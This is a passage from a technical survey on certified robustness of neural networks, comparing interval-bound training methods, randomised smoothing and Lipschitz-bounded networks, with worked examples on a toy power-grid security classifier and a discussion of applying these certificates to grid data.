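### IBP training

Gowal and colleagues (2018) showed that interval bounds, the cheapest and loosest kind, work well as a training loss. Their method computes the lowest score that IBP allows, s_IBP, and minimises

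κ · loss(s) + (1 − κ) · loss(s_IBP)

The weight κ sets how much the clean example counts toward the combined loss. On the toy network at ε = 0.15, s_IBP is −0.2, which gives a loss of 0.798, well above the true worst-case loss of 0.644. With κ = 0.5, the combined loss would be 0.656.

For this network the interval bound has a simple form. The score at the measured point is 0.4, and each of the four first-layer weights has size 1, so

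s_IBP = 0.4 − ε · (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.4 − 4ε

The true minimum is 0.4 − 2ε because the two weights on x₂ cancel in the real score. IBP does not account for this cancellation, so both weights still lower its bound. In effect, the IBP loss penalizes every weight, and the penalty grows with ε.

The intervals can become very wide in a deep network. If every layer tripled their width, seven layers would multiply it by 2,187. A new network trained at the full radius would then lower its loss most easily by shrinking all its weights until it gave nearly the same output for every input. Three precautions address this problem.

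- During a few warm-up epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), training uses only the clean loss.
- In the ramp-up that follows, ε grows gradually from zero to its final value. Recent schedules increase it exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that. On the toy network, the IBP loss would rise from 0.513 at ε = 0 through 0.598 at 0.05 and 0.693 at 0.1 to 0.798 at 0.15.
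- Over the same period, κ falls from 1 to a lower final value, originally zero.

Gowal and colleagues needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up by starting from random weights small enough to keep the intervals from exploding and by adding a penalty that keeps active and inactive neurons in balance. Nearly all later methods use the same approach. Some also dropped the gradual change in κ as unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues now consider that a mistake. In their experiments, IBP did better with more training time on the clean loss than had become usual.

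The final ε can also exceed the radius that the developer wants to certify. This costs some clean accuracy and often raises certified accuracy.

### Tighter bounds and smaller boxes

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear relaxation only for the last step. Its loss contains a mixture of two lower bounds on the score:

β · s_CROWN-IBP + (1 − β) · s_IBP

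Training usually starts near β = 1 and moves towards β = 0, so it begins with the tighter bound and finishes with plain intervals. In the toy network, the interval limits on z₁ and z₂ are exact, so s_CROWN-IBP equals CROWN's 0.05 and its loss is 0.668. At β = 0.5, the mixed score is −0.075 and the loss is 0.731.

SABR (Müller and colleagues, 2023) keeps the intervals but applies them to a smaller box. It first runs PGD to find a bad input. It then draws a box of radius τε around that input, with τ between 0 and 1, and shifts it where necessary so that it stays inside the perturbation set. On the toy network with τ = 0.2, the box has a radius of 0.03. PGD ends at (0.95, 0.6), so the centre moves back to (0.92, 0.6), and IBP gives

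- z₁ between 0.46 and 0.58,
- z₂ between 0.26 and 0.38,
- a lowest score of 1 − 0.58 − 0.38 = 0.04, with a loss of 0.673.

This is close to the true 0.644, but the SABR loss is not guaranteed to lie above the worst case. If PGD had failed and left the box at (0.8, 0.6), the lowest score would have been 0.28 and the loss 0.563, which is too low. A smaller τ makes the method more like adversarial training, and τ = 1 gives IBP. For small radii, SABR can also multiply the interval limits by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, which further weakens the penalty on the weights.

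MTL-IBP (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) is simpler still, as it just averages the two losses:

(1 − α) · loss(s_adv) + α · loss(s_IBP)

Here s_adv is the score at the point PGD found. With equal weights, the toy network's loss is (0.644 + 0.798) / 2 = 0.721. De Palma and colleagues also used equal weights for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but smaller radii need a much smaller α. The search for s_adv may also use a larger radius than the interval bound.

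Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP trains on a valid upper bound. This does not weaken the certificate, because a sound verifier checks the finished network, however it was trained. It does make the network harder to verify. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, attacks failed on 56.1% of the images for the IBP network, and the verifier certified 56.0%. For the MTL-IBP network, the figures were 67.7% and 64.4%, so it was more robust, but 3.3% of the images survived attack without being certified.

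### Why loose bounds can train better

Tighter bounds mostly haven't produced better networks, though one would expect them to by making the loss more accurate. Researchers have tried several kinds of linear relaxation in training, but Mao and colleagues still judged interval bounds, the least precise, to be the most effective.

Part of the explanation is that training needs a loss that changes predictably when a weight changes more than it needs an accurate one. If all the other weights stay fixed, the IBP bound is a continuous, piecewise linear function of any single weight. The CROWN bound can jump, because the usual version of CROWN gives the lower line of an undecided ReLU slope 1 if u is larger than −l, and slope 0 otherwise. Suppose the input of a ReLU ranges from −0.49 to 0.50. The lower line is then z itself, and its lowest value is −0.49. If a small weight change shifts the range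 to −0.50 to 0.49, the lower line becomes flat and its lowest value jumps to zero. Such jumps are a problem for gradient descent, which relies on small steps having small effects.

The upper line has no such jump, but its slope, u / (u − l), depends on weights in all the earlier layers, and the final bound multiplies slopes from many layers. A change in one early weight can therefore have large effects that are hard to predict. Mao and colleagues credit Lee and colleagues (2021) with explaining the lack of smoothness, and Jovanović and colleagues (2022) with explaining the jumps and the sensitivity.

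The other part is that IBP training changes the network until the intervals are no longer so loose. Suppose that training replaced the toy network by

t = 2 − 2 · ReLU(x₁)

At the measured point, the score is still 0.4 and the true minimum at ε = 0.15 is still 0.1. Because the new network has no weights on x₂, IBP now gives exactly 0.1, and the IBP loss falls from 0.798 to 0.644 without any change in real robustness at this point. Training on the exact worst case would not favor the new network here.

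The new network also makes an error that the original does not. With flows of 0.8 on line 1-2 and 1.3 on line 1-3, the original network gives a score of −0.1 and returns "insecure", which is correct because line 1-3 is carrying more than its rating of 1.0. The new network does not use x₂, so it gives a score of 0.4 and returns "secure". In this small example, IBP unnecessarily penalised weights at one operating point that were needed to classify another correctly. SABR and MTL-IBP gain accuracy mainly by reducing that penalty.

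Kaulen and colleagues' retuned results suggest that the advantage of loose bounds depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP certified 60.9% of the images and plain IBP 56.0%. The best CROWN-IBP networks at that radius kept β fairly high to the end, so their training used the tighter bound throughout. At 8/255, β had to finish near zero, and IBP was ahead by about one point. This fits the explanation above, since a larger radius leaves more ReLUs undecided and only an undecided ReLU needs sloping lines.

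### What interval bounds cannot do

Perhaps a cleverly arranged network could keep the toy network's behaviour and still have exact interval bounds. When the total load is above 1.0, the toy score equals

s = 2 − x₁ − max(x₁, x₂)

so the question is whether some ReLU network computes the larger of two numbers in a form that IBP bounds exactly on every box.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of x₁ and x₂ and also have exact IBP bounds. Suppose one could, for inputs between 0 and 1. Where x₁ is larger, the output does not depend on x₂, so the exact output interval is a single point when only x₂ varies. Radii in IBP add and never cancel, so any ReLU that is active there and affects the output must have zero weight on x₂. It then depends only on x₁ and is active either above or below some value of x₁. That region always includes points where x₂ is larger, and there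 the same argument shows that its weight on x₁ must also be zero. The same reasoning applies with the inputs swapped, so no ReLU that affects the output depends on either input, and the network's output is constant.

Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that no ReLU network of any depth computes this maximum with exact bounds, even if the verifier replaces the intervals with the best linear relaxation that treats each neuron separately. However, Baader and colleagues had proved in 2020 that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has interval bounds as close as desired to the exact ones. The 2020 theorem guarantees that the network exists, but not that it has a practical size or that gradient descent will find it.

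Exact interval bounds are unattainable even for quite simple functions, though nearly exact bounds are possible in principle. Nearly exact bounds are harder to obtain in deeper networks because the error of interval bound propagation (IBP) grows exponentially with the number of layers. Some developers therefore now make their networks wider instead of deeper.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Higher certified accuracy usually means lower clean accuracy, and settings such as κ, τ and α determine the balance. Most authors published results for only one setting of each method they compared. They often copied the results for competing methods from earlier papers that had used a different verifier or less computing time. Mao and colleagues reran the methods with common code and careful tuning. Nearly all of them improved, and the advantage of the newer methods shrank. Some published programs had also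 mishandled batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over a group of examples.

Kaulen and colleagues mapped the whole trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. For each method, they searched for the Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can rise without a fall in the other. They ran three searches of 100 trials per method and benchmark, using an optimiser that chooses each new trial based on the results of earlier ones. The optimiser tuned all the settings together, including the learning rate, the schedules and the training radius. They estimated certified accuracy during the search with bounds that are quick to compute, then ran α,β-CROWN on selected networks from each front for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

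The table shows clean and certified accuracy in percent. The rows for ordinary and adversarial training come from Mao and colleagues, and the others come from Kaulen and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues list two networks for each case, and the table includes the one with the higher certified accuracy. All the networks have the same seven-layer design. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and larger photographs than CIFAR-10.

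| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 / not tested | 91.3 / not tested | 48.0 / not tested |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7 / about 0 | 78.7 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
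| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Certified training substantially reduces clean accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, MTL-IBP loses 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 37 points at 8/255. At the larger radius, the certified network misclassifies nearly half of the images, compared with about one in eleven for an ordinary network. Its robustness can be proven for about one image in three.

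Newer methods have made progress at small radii. SABR tends to give the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy, though the two methods are very close on CIFAR-10. Tuning alone also made a large difference. As first published, MTL-IBP reached 37.6% clean and 26.1% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and retuning raised these by about 2 and 4.5 points respectively.

Certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255 has barely risen since 2021, when Shi and colleagues reached 35.0% with plain IBP. The best figure in the table, also from plain IBP, is 35.4%. Clean accuracy has improved by a few points at similar certified accuracy, but Kaulen and colleagues found all four methods broadly comparable at this radius. They found the same on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.3.

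Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The researchers trained the same settings with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so they treat only larger differences as significant.

### Tuning on the test set

All of these numbers are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images, which should stay unseen until the end. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main study to keep it comparable, though they call the practice "clearly problematic". To measure its effect, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings.

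At 2/255, every front from this stricter procedure was worse throughout than the front tuned on the test set, as was nearly every front at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new data. The evidence that they overestimated it is convincing, but the amount is less certain, because setting aside a fifth of the images may also leave fewer for training, which would itself lower accuracy.

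A grid operator can avoid this problem by withholding a final set of operating points from the developers. Without that set, it would be unwise to plan on the accuracies in the table.

### Adversarial distillation

A more recent method changes the adversarial half of the loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, start with an adversarially trained network, the teacher, and train a second network of the same design, the student, to imitate it. Their loss is

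(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x_adv) + α · loss(s_IBP)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The student receives the attacked example and learns to match the teacher's output on the clean one. The interval bound is computed without the teacher.

The student may benefit from having a finite target. With ordinary labels, a higher score for the correct class always lowers the logistic loss, and large scores tend to need large weights. If the teacher gives "secure" a probability of 80%, the student's loss is lowest at a score of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and rises beyond it.

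With this method, called AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues achieved certified accuracies of 65.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 28.2% on Tiny ImageNet. They describe these as the best results for ReLU networks, which is true against the baselines they used, mostly taken from Mao and colleagues. Compared with the retuned networks, AD-CERT is about half a percentage point ahead on CIFAR-10, which is roughly the variation between seeds, and 2.5 points behind MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet.

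They also report that AD-CERT leads CC-DIST, another distillation method, by up to 5.4 points when both run in the same software. However, they ran CC-DIST with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and it certified 59.8% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with the 64.6% its own author had reported. Much of the lead may therefore come from tuning and the choice of teacher.

Their experiments also show that the results are sensitive to the weight α. As they lowered it in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose throughout. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the heavy interval penalty had been reducing both accuracies, but it fell sharply once the penalty became too weak to keep the bounds tight.

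The gap between the teachers and their students shows how much could still be gained. At 8/255, the teacher had a clean accuracy of 73.6% and the student 53.7%, but attacks failed on 42.0% of the images for the teacher and 36.7% for the student. Most of the student's extra mistakes were on images where attacks could also fool the teacher. SortNet, whose architecture limits its sensitivity to input changes, certified 40.4% of images at this radius, well above every ReLU network here. The next section covers such architectures.

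### Certified training still leaves work for the verifier

Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six image classifiers in his VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark. According to Ladner and colleagues, one of them has a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. This is better than anything in the table above, and it also beats AD-CERT on both measures.

A wider version of the same network had a higher clean accuracy, 85.4%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. It could still be the more robust of the two, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of the images, and these count as uncertified. The share of images on which the wider network is stable lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the narrower one.

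α,β-CROWN had earlier left 18 of the 60 competition instances undecided after 1,000 seconds. Its 38 answers in the competition were 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck, in second place, had 22 proofs and the same number of counterexamples. SuperSimple, the baseline without splitting, proved none. The blended losses have evidently produced networks for which a quick bound is often not enough.

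Longer time limits are a poor solution to this. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the fronts did not change, although the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. They would like researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify rather than use ever longer runs to collect a few more proofs. Grid operators have even more reason to want such networks, since a local certificate must be recomputed for each new measurement.

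### From photographs to grid data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from three image datasets, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to other data or other kinds of perturbation. Grid data differ from images in ways that could make certified training easier or harder.

Grid networks can be easier to certify than image classifiers because they can have far fewer inputs. The 14-bus network in the first section has four, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Interval radii are sums over inputs, so fewer inputs generally mean tighter bounds, and an exact verifier can often handle small networks even without special training. The sparse 162-bus network, for example, was both accurate and quick to verify. Developers of such networks may not have to accept a loss near 11 points, and should first check whether ordinary training with some pruning is good enough. Networks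 that set generator output have no label to keep stable, so training on bounds takes a different form, which a later section describes.

Certified training is harder near the boundary between the classes, because grid operating points form a continuum and the perturbation sets of points with different labels can overlap. This practically never happens with images, since a photograph of a frog differs from one of a lorry by far more than 8/255 in many pixels. Suppose the training data for the toy network contain a secure point with flows of 0.95 and 0.6 and an insecure one with flows of 1.05 and 0.6, where line 1-2 is overloaded. At ε = 0.15, the first set covers values of x₁ from 0.80 to 1.10 and the second from 0.90 to 1.20. Certified training then requires the network to label the same readings between 0.90 and 1.10 both "secure" and "insecure", which no choice of weights can do, however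 tight the bounds are. The loss will push the network's boundary away from whichever class has more examples nearby, so the overlapping readings get that class's label. This would cause many false alarms in the 14-bus data, where 99% of the points were unsafe, and missed overloads if the training data were mostly safe.

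## Randomised smoothing and networks with bounded sensitivity

Certified training uses one radius for every training point, which causes problems where secure and insecure points lie close together. Two other types of method return a separate radius for each input, so a point near the security boundary gets a small one. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a built-in limit on how fast their output can change, and can certify an input with one evaluation.

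### Certifying a vote

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. The method needs a base classifier f, a noise level σ, a number of votes n and an error probability α, and it certifies an input in four steps.

- It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs f on about 100 such copies, and takes the most frequent label as its candidate.
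- It runs f on n fresh noisy copies and counts the votes for the candidate.
- From the count it computes a lower confidence bound p on the share of votes that the candidate would get from infinitely many copies. The bound is too high with a probability of at most α.
- If p is above 1/2, it returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, Φ(2) ≈ 0.977, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. The radius is measured in the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

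On the toy network at (0.8, 0.6) with σ = 0.1, a noisy copy is almost never labelled "insecure" unless the noise raises x₁ to at least 1.0, two standard deviations away. In the long run, 97.7% of the votes are "secure", so the radius is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is the distance to the nearest point where the label changes. A finite number of votes gives a slightly smaller radius. With α = 0.001, a typical result of 977 "secure" votes out of 1,000 gives p = 0.958 and a radius of 0.173, while 100,000 votes give a radius of about 0.197.

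The proof for two classes considers a shift of the input by a distance r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The vote count does not show where the copies labelled "insecure" lie. In the worst case they fill everything beyond a flat boundary, on the side towards which the cloud moves. The share of "secure" votes then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

and it stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved the converse. For any longer shift, some classifier with the same vote share would change its label, so the votes alone cannot support a larger guarantee. The toy network's boundary is a straight line near this point, which is why smoothing does so well there.

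The certificate belongs to the vote and not to f, so an operator has to use the vote in daily operation too.

### Why the network has to train with noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is large only if f gives nearly all the noisy copies the same label. With 118 inputs and σ = 0.1, the noise vector has a length of about 0.1 × √118 = 1.09, so hardly any copy lies close to the original. A network trained only on clean data has had no examples in that region and may return almost any label there. Independent noise also breaks the physical relations between grid measurements. If a third reading gave the flow on line 2-3 of the toy grid, it would equal x₁ − x₂ in every clean example, but almost never after noise was added.

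Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy copies with the same σ. A newer approach, described in *Beyond Classification* (2025), adds noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model (a generative network trained to remove noise from images), and passes the result to an unmodified, off-the-shelf classifier. When the diffusion model estimates the noise wrongly, the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this with a special training objective for the classifier, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapt the denoising to each input and report better clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000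 classes. To use these methods, a grid operator would first need a denoiser trained on grid data.

### What the votes cost

The best possible result is a unanimous vote, for which p = α^(1/n). With σ = 0.1 and α = 0.001, 1,000 unanimous votes give p = 0.9931 and a radius of 0.246. With 100,000 votes, p is 0.99993 and the radius is 0.381, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by only about 55%. This is true even if f returns "secure" everywhere.

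In 2019, a certificate with 100,000 votes took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Grid networks are much smaller. At the speed of the 14-bus network, 1,000 votes in sequence would take 0.07 seconds and 100,000 would take 7 seconds. After about 3,000 sequential votes, however, the network would be no faster than the conventional calculation. Votes can run in parallel, as Cullen and colleagues point out, which saves a lot of time on a graphics processor. Seven seconds is acceptable for a dispatch program that runs every five minutes, but far too long for an emergency control that must act within a fraction of a second or for screening thousands of scenarios.

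Two recent shortcuts need some caution. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrates it once on known cases, so that the predicted radii hold with high probability. This calibration assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration cases, which may not be true during a storm or an attack. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linearised network. It reports certificates nearly ten times faster and a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These figures are only estimates unless the method also bounds the error from linearising the network.

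### The error probability and abstention

Some researchers reject smoothing because its guarantee is only probabilistic. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a paper on Lipschitz-bounded networks, considers even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unsuitable for security-critical uses. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (Su and Zhao, 2024) makes a similar objection for grids. The usual setting, α = 0.001, is indeed too lax for a grid operator. Issuing one certificate every five minutes produces about 105,000 a year, and this setting would allow about 105 of them to be false.

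However, when the vote is unanimous, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many votes for the same radius, because the number of votes needed is proportional to the logarithm of 1/α. At that level, a bug in the program is more likely than bad luck in the sampling to cause a false certificate.

Abstention may be the larger practical problem. A few votes are usually enough if the operator needs only a label and no radius, but the program still abstains when the leading label is not clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' program abstained on 12% of the images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. On the toy network at x₁ = 0.99, about 54% of the votes are "secure", a lead that is usually too small for 1,000 votes to confirm. Abstentions therefore cluster near the security boundary. In a screening task, each abstention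 only adds the time for a conventional calculation, but many would occur together on a day when the grid is under stress. Cohen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who changes an input by slightly less than the certified radius can force abstentions at a high rate.

### Many inputs, different units

An ℓ2 radius R allows a single input to change by R, but if all d inputs may change at once, each can change by only R/√d. For 118 inputs, the radius of 0.246 from 1,000 unanimous votes therefore guarantees about 0.023 per input in the ℓ∞ norm, and 100,000 votes raise this to 0.035. By the converse theorem, a better statistical analysis of the same votes could not improve these guarantees. To guarantee 0.1 per input with 1,000 votes, σ would have to be about 0.44, almost half the range of an input scaled from 0 to 1. Few security classifiers could still label copies with that much noise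 correctly. Even on the two-input toy network, smoothing can certify at most 0.141 per reading, although the true limit is 0.2.

Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images also tolerate more noise. Neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so the noise averages out and σ can grow with the resolution. Putting two meters on every line of a grid gives the same benefit, but doubling the number of buses probably does not, because the additional measurements come from other places. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists another reply, which is to compress the inputs to fewer numbers before adding noise. This could suit grids, where a few loads and generators determine many flows.

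Equal noise on all inputs makes little sense when they have different physical units. Noise of 0.1 on a flow in the toy grid might mean 10 MW, which is moderate. The same noise on a voltage magnitude, measured as a fraction of its nominal value, would be 10%, more than the whole range in which voltages normally stay. The remedy is to choose a noise level σᵢ for each input, which is the same as dividing each input by its σᵢ first and then adding equal noise. The certified set becomes an ellipsoid:

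(δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … < Φ⁻¹(p)²

With σ = 0.1 for flows and 0.002 for voltages, 1,000 unanimous votes certify the prediction against an error of up to 0.246 in one flow or 0.005 in one voltage. An operator could make each σᵢ proportional to the typical error of its sensor. But the noise levels must not depend on the measured values, because the proof compares two noise distributions of the same shape. Tuning σ separately for each operating point would therefore require an additional proof.

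### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that smoothing is a special case of a more general method. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. If p(x) is the exact share of "secure" votes at x, the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has L of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The function is zero when the vote is tied, so dividing its value at x by 1/σ gives a certified radius.

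The same division works for any score with a known Lipschitz constant L. An input change of length r alters the score by at most L·r, so a positive score s cannot reach zero within a distance of s/L. With many classes, the radius in the ℓ2 norm is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L.

Finding L is the difficult part. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. In the ℓ∞ norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix, and a ReLU's is 1. The toy network's first layer has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its constant is 2. The output layer has two weights of −1, so its constant is also 2. The product is 4, which certifies a radius of 0.4/4 = 0.1. The true constant is 2, because changing both readings by up to ε changes s by at most 2ε. Using the true constant certifies a radius of 0.4/2 = 0.2, which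 is the exact radius.

The product is pessimistic because it combines worst cases that no single input change can cause together. The interval bounds, which also stop at 0.1 here, are pessimistic for the same reason. In a deep network, the excess multiplies from layer to layer.

In the ℓ2 norm, though, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact on the toy network. Each layer has a constant of √2, so the product is 2. The first layer's matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. The first layer's matrix therefore stretches every direction by √2, so multiplying the constants does not overestimate the network's sensitivity. Most designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers for this reason.

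### Building and training such networks

One way to get orthogonal layers is to add a penalty to the loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. The trained W is only approximately orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant is not strictly known.

A more reliable way is to compute W from parameters θ that gradient descent can change freely, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2 × 2 matrix, this is a rotation whose angle is the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ. After training, W can usually be stored, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one. Such formulas require a lot of computation during training. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reduces this computation with low-rank matrices in a network called BRONet.

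LipNeXt starts from an orthogonal W and, instead of using the formula, multiplies it by a small rotation at every training step, which adds at most five matrix multiplications. Small errors accumulate, so the program restores exact orthogonality once per epoch.

ReLUs work poorly in this scheme. The absolute value |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and has a constant of 1, but the two layers that compute it each have an ℓ2 norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2. Designers often replace ReLUs with functions that sort pairs of numbers or take absolute values. According to Brau and colleagues, ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can also approximate any function with a constant of 1. The proof covers only networks with a single output, which is enough for a secure/insecure classifier.

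A small Lipschitz constant L does not guarantee a large certified radius, because the differences between class scores may be small too. The loss must therefore also favour a large margin, for instance by penalising any example whose correct class leads the next highest score by less than √2·L·ε. Brau and colleagues compare two image classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but this fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24. Even with a large-margin loss, two nearby inputs with different labels cannot both have large certified radii.

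The constant must also never be too small, because the certified radius would then be too large. The power method, a common algorithm for computing a layer's norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a false certificate. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier classed 98.42% of the MNIST test images as robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, while attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. Estimating the constant from random samples, an approach that Su and Zhao mention among earlier work, can also underestimate it, because the sample may miss the steepest direction.

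### Results and comparison

The best recent results for Lipschitz-bounded networks come from LipNeXt. With 512 million parameters and extra training images from a diffusion model, it reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% of the images at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. BRONet, also trained with extra images, certified 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5%, so LipNeXt's lead at the two larger radii is only about one percentage point.

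On ImageNet, smoothing is still well ahead at large radii. LipNeXt with two billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and certifies 22.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at the same radius with a clean accuracy of 57%, though only on 500 images and with their 0.1% error probability. Denoisers have improved smoothing since then, so the present gap is probably wider.

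Comparing either family with IBP-based training is harder because the norms differ. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values per image, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 contains every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.95/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% therefore also holds for ℓ∞ changes of that size, just below the 2/255 at which MTL-IBP certified 64.5%. LipNeXt had much higher clean accuracy, but it also had far more parameters and training data. A certificate for 2/255 in ℓ∞, by contrast, guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255. Lipschitz-bounded networks can also target ℓ∞ directly, and one that does, SortNet, beat the ReLU networks at 8/255.

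| | IBP-based training with a verifier | Randomised smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | deterministic, usually ℓ∞ | probabilistic, ℓ2 with Gaussian noise | deterministic, usually ℓ2 |
| Cost of one certificate | from about two evaluations (IBP) to 1,000 seconds or more | about 1,000 to 100,000 evaluations | one evaluation |
| Limits on the network | layers must be easy to bound | almost none | special layers, no ordinary attention |
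| Clean / certified accuracy | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255: 79.9% / 64.5% | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0: 57% / 37% (2019) | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255: 92.7% / 55.8%; ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0: 41.0% / 22.4% |

### Use on grid data

These accuracies all come from photographs. Su and Zhao, using a 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid, discuss smoothing but chose α,β-CROWN for their stability classifier, which took 0.196 seconds per case on average. Their network needs up to 0.01 seconds per evaluation, so even 1,000 votes in sequence could take 10 seconds. Smoothing's main advantage is that it works on networks too large for a verifier, but grid networks are rarely that large. Smoothing makes more sense for a network bought as a black box. The theorem covers any function, including one with rounding errors or hidden switches, provided that the votes run the same way during certification and operation. Only the small rounding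 errors in the noise need separate treatment.

Lipschitz-bounded networks seem better suited to fast decisions, since the certificate takes almost no computation. They also benefit from more training data. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set on CIFAR-10 adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy. An operator can produce more labelled grid cases by running the simulator for longer, without the manual labelling that photographs need.

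Smoothing can also handle numerical outputs by averaging the outputs for the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues point out in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) that an average can be worse than any of its parts. If the outputs for half the copies steer a drone left around an obstacle and the other half steer it right, the average steers it into the obstacle. They group similar outputs and average within each group, which reduced collisions of a simulated quadrotor by 90% compared with the previous best smoothing method. They name electrical grids as a possible application but did not test one. A network that sets generator output could have the same problem. If half the noisy copies give 0 MW for a unit and half give 100 MW, the average is 50 MW, which may be below the unit's minimum running output.

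## Certificates for networks that classify grid security or estimate grid state

Most neural networks for power grids are small enough for a verifier to check directly, so researchers have seldom needed smoothing or bounded sensitivity to certify them. They have verified two kinds of network that assess the grid without controlling it. Security classifiers label an operating point "secure" or "insecure", and state estimators compute voltages across the grid from a few measurements.

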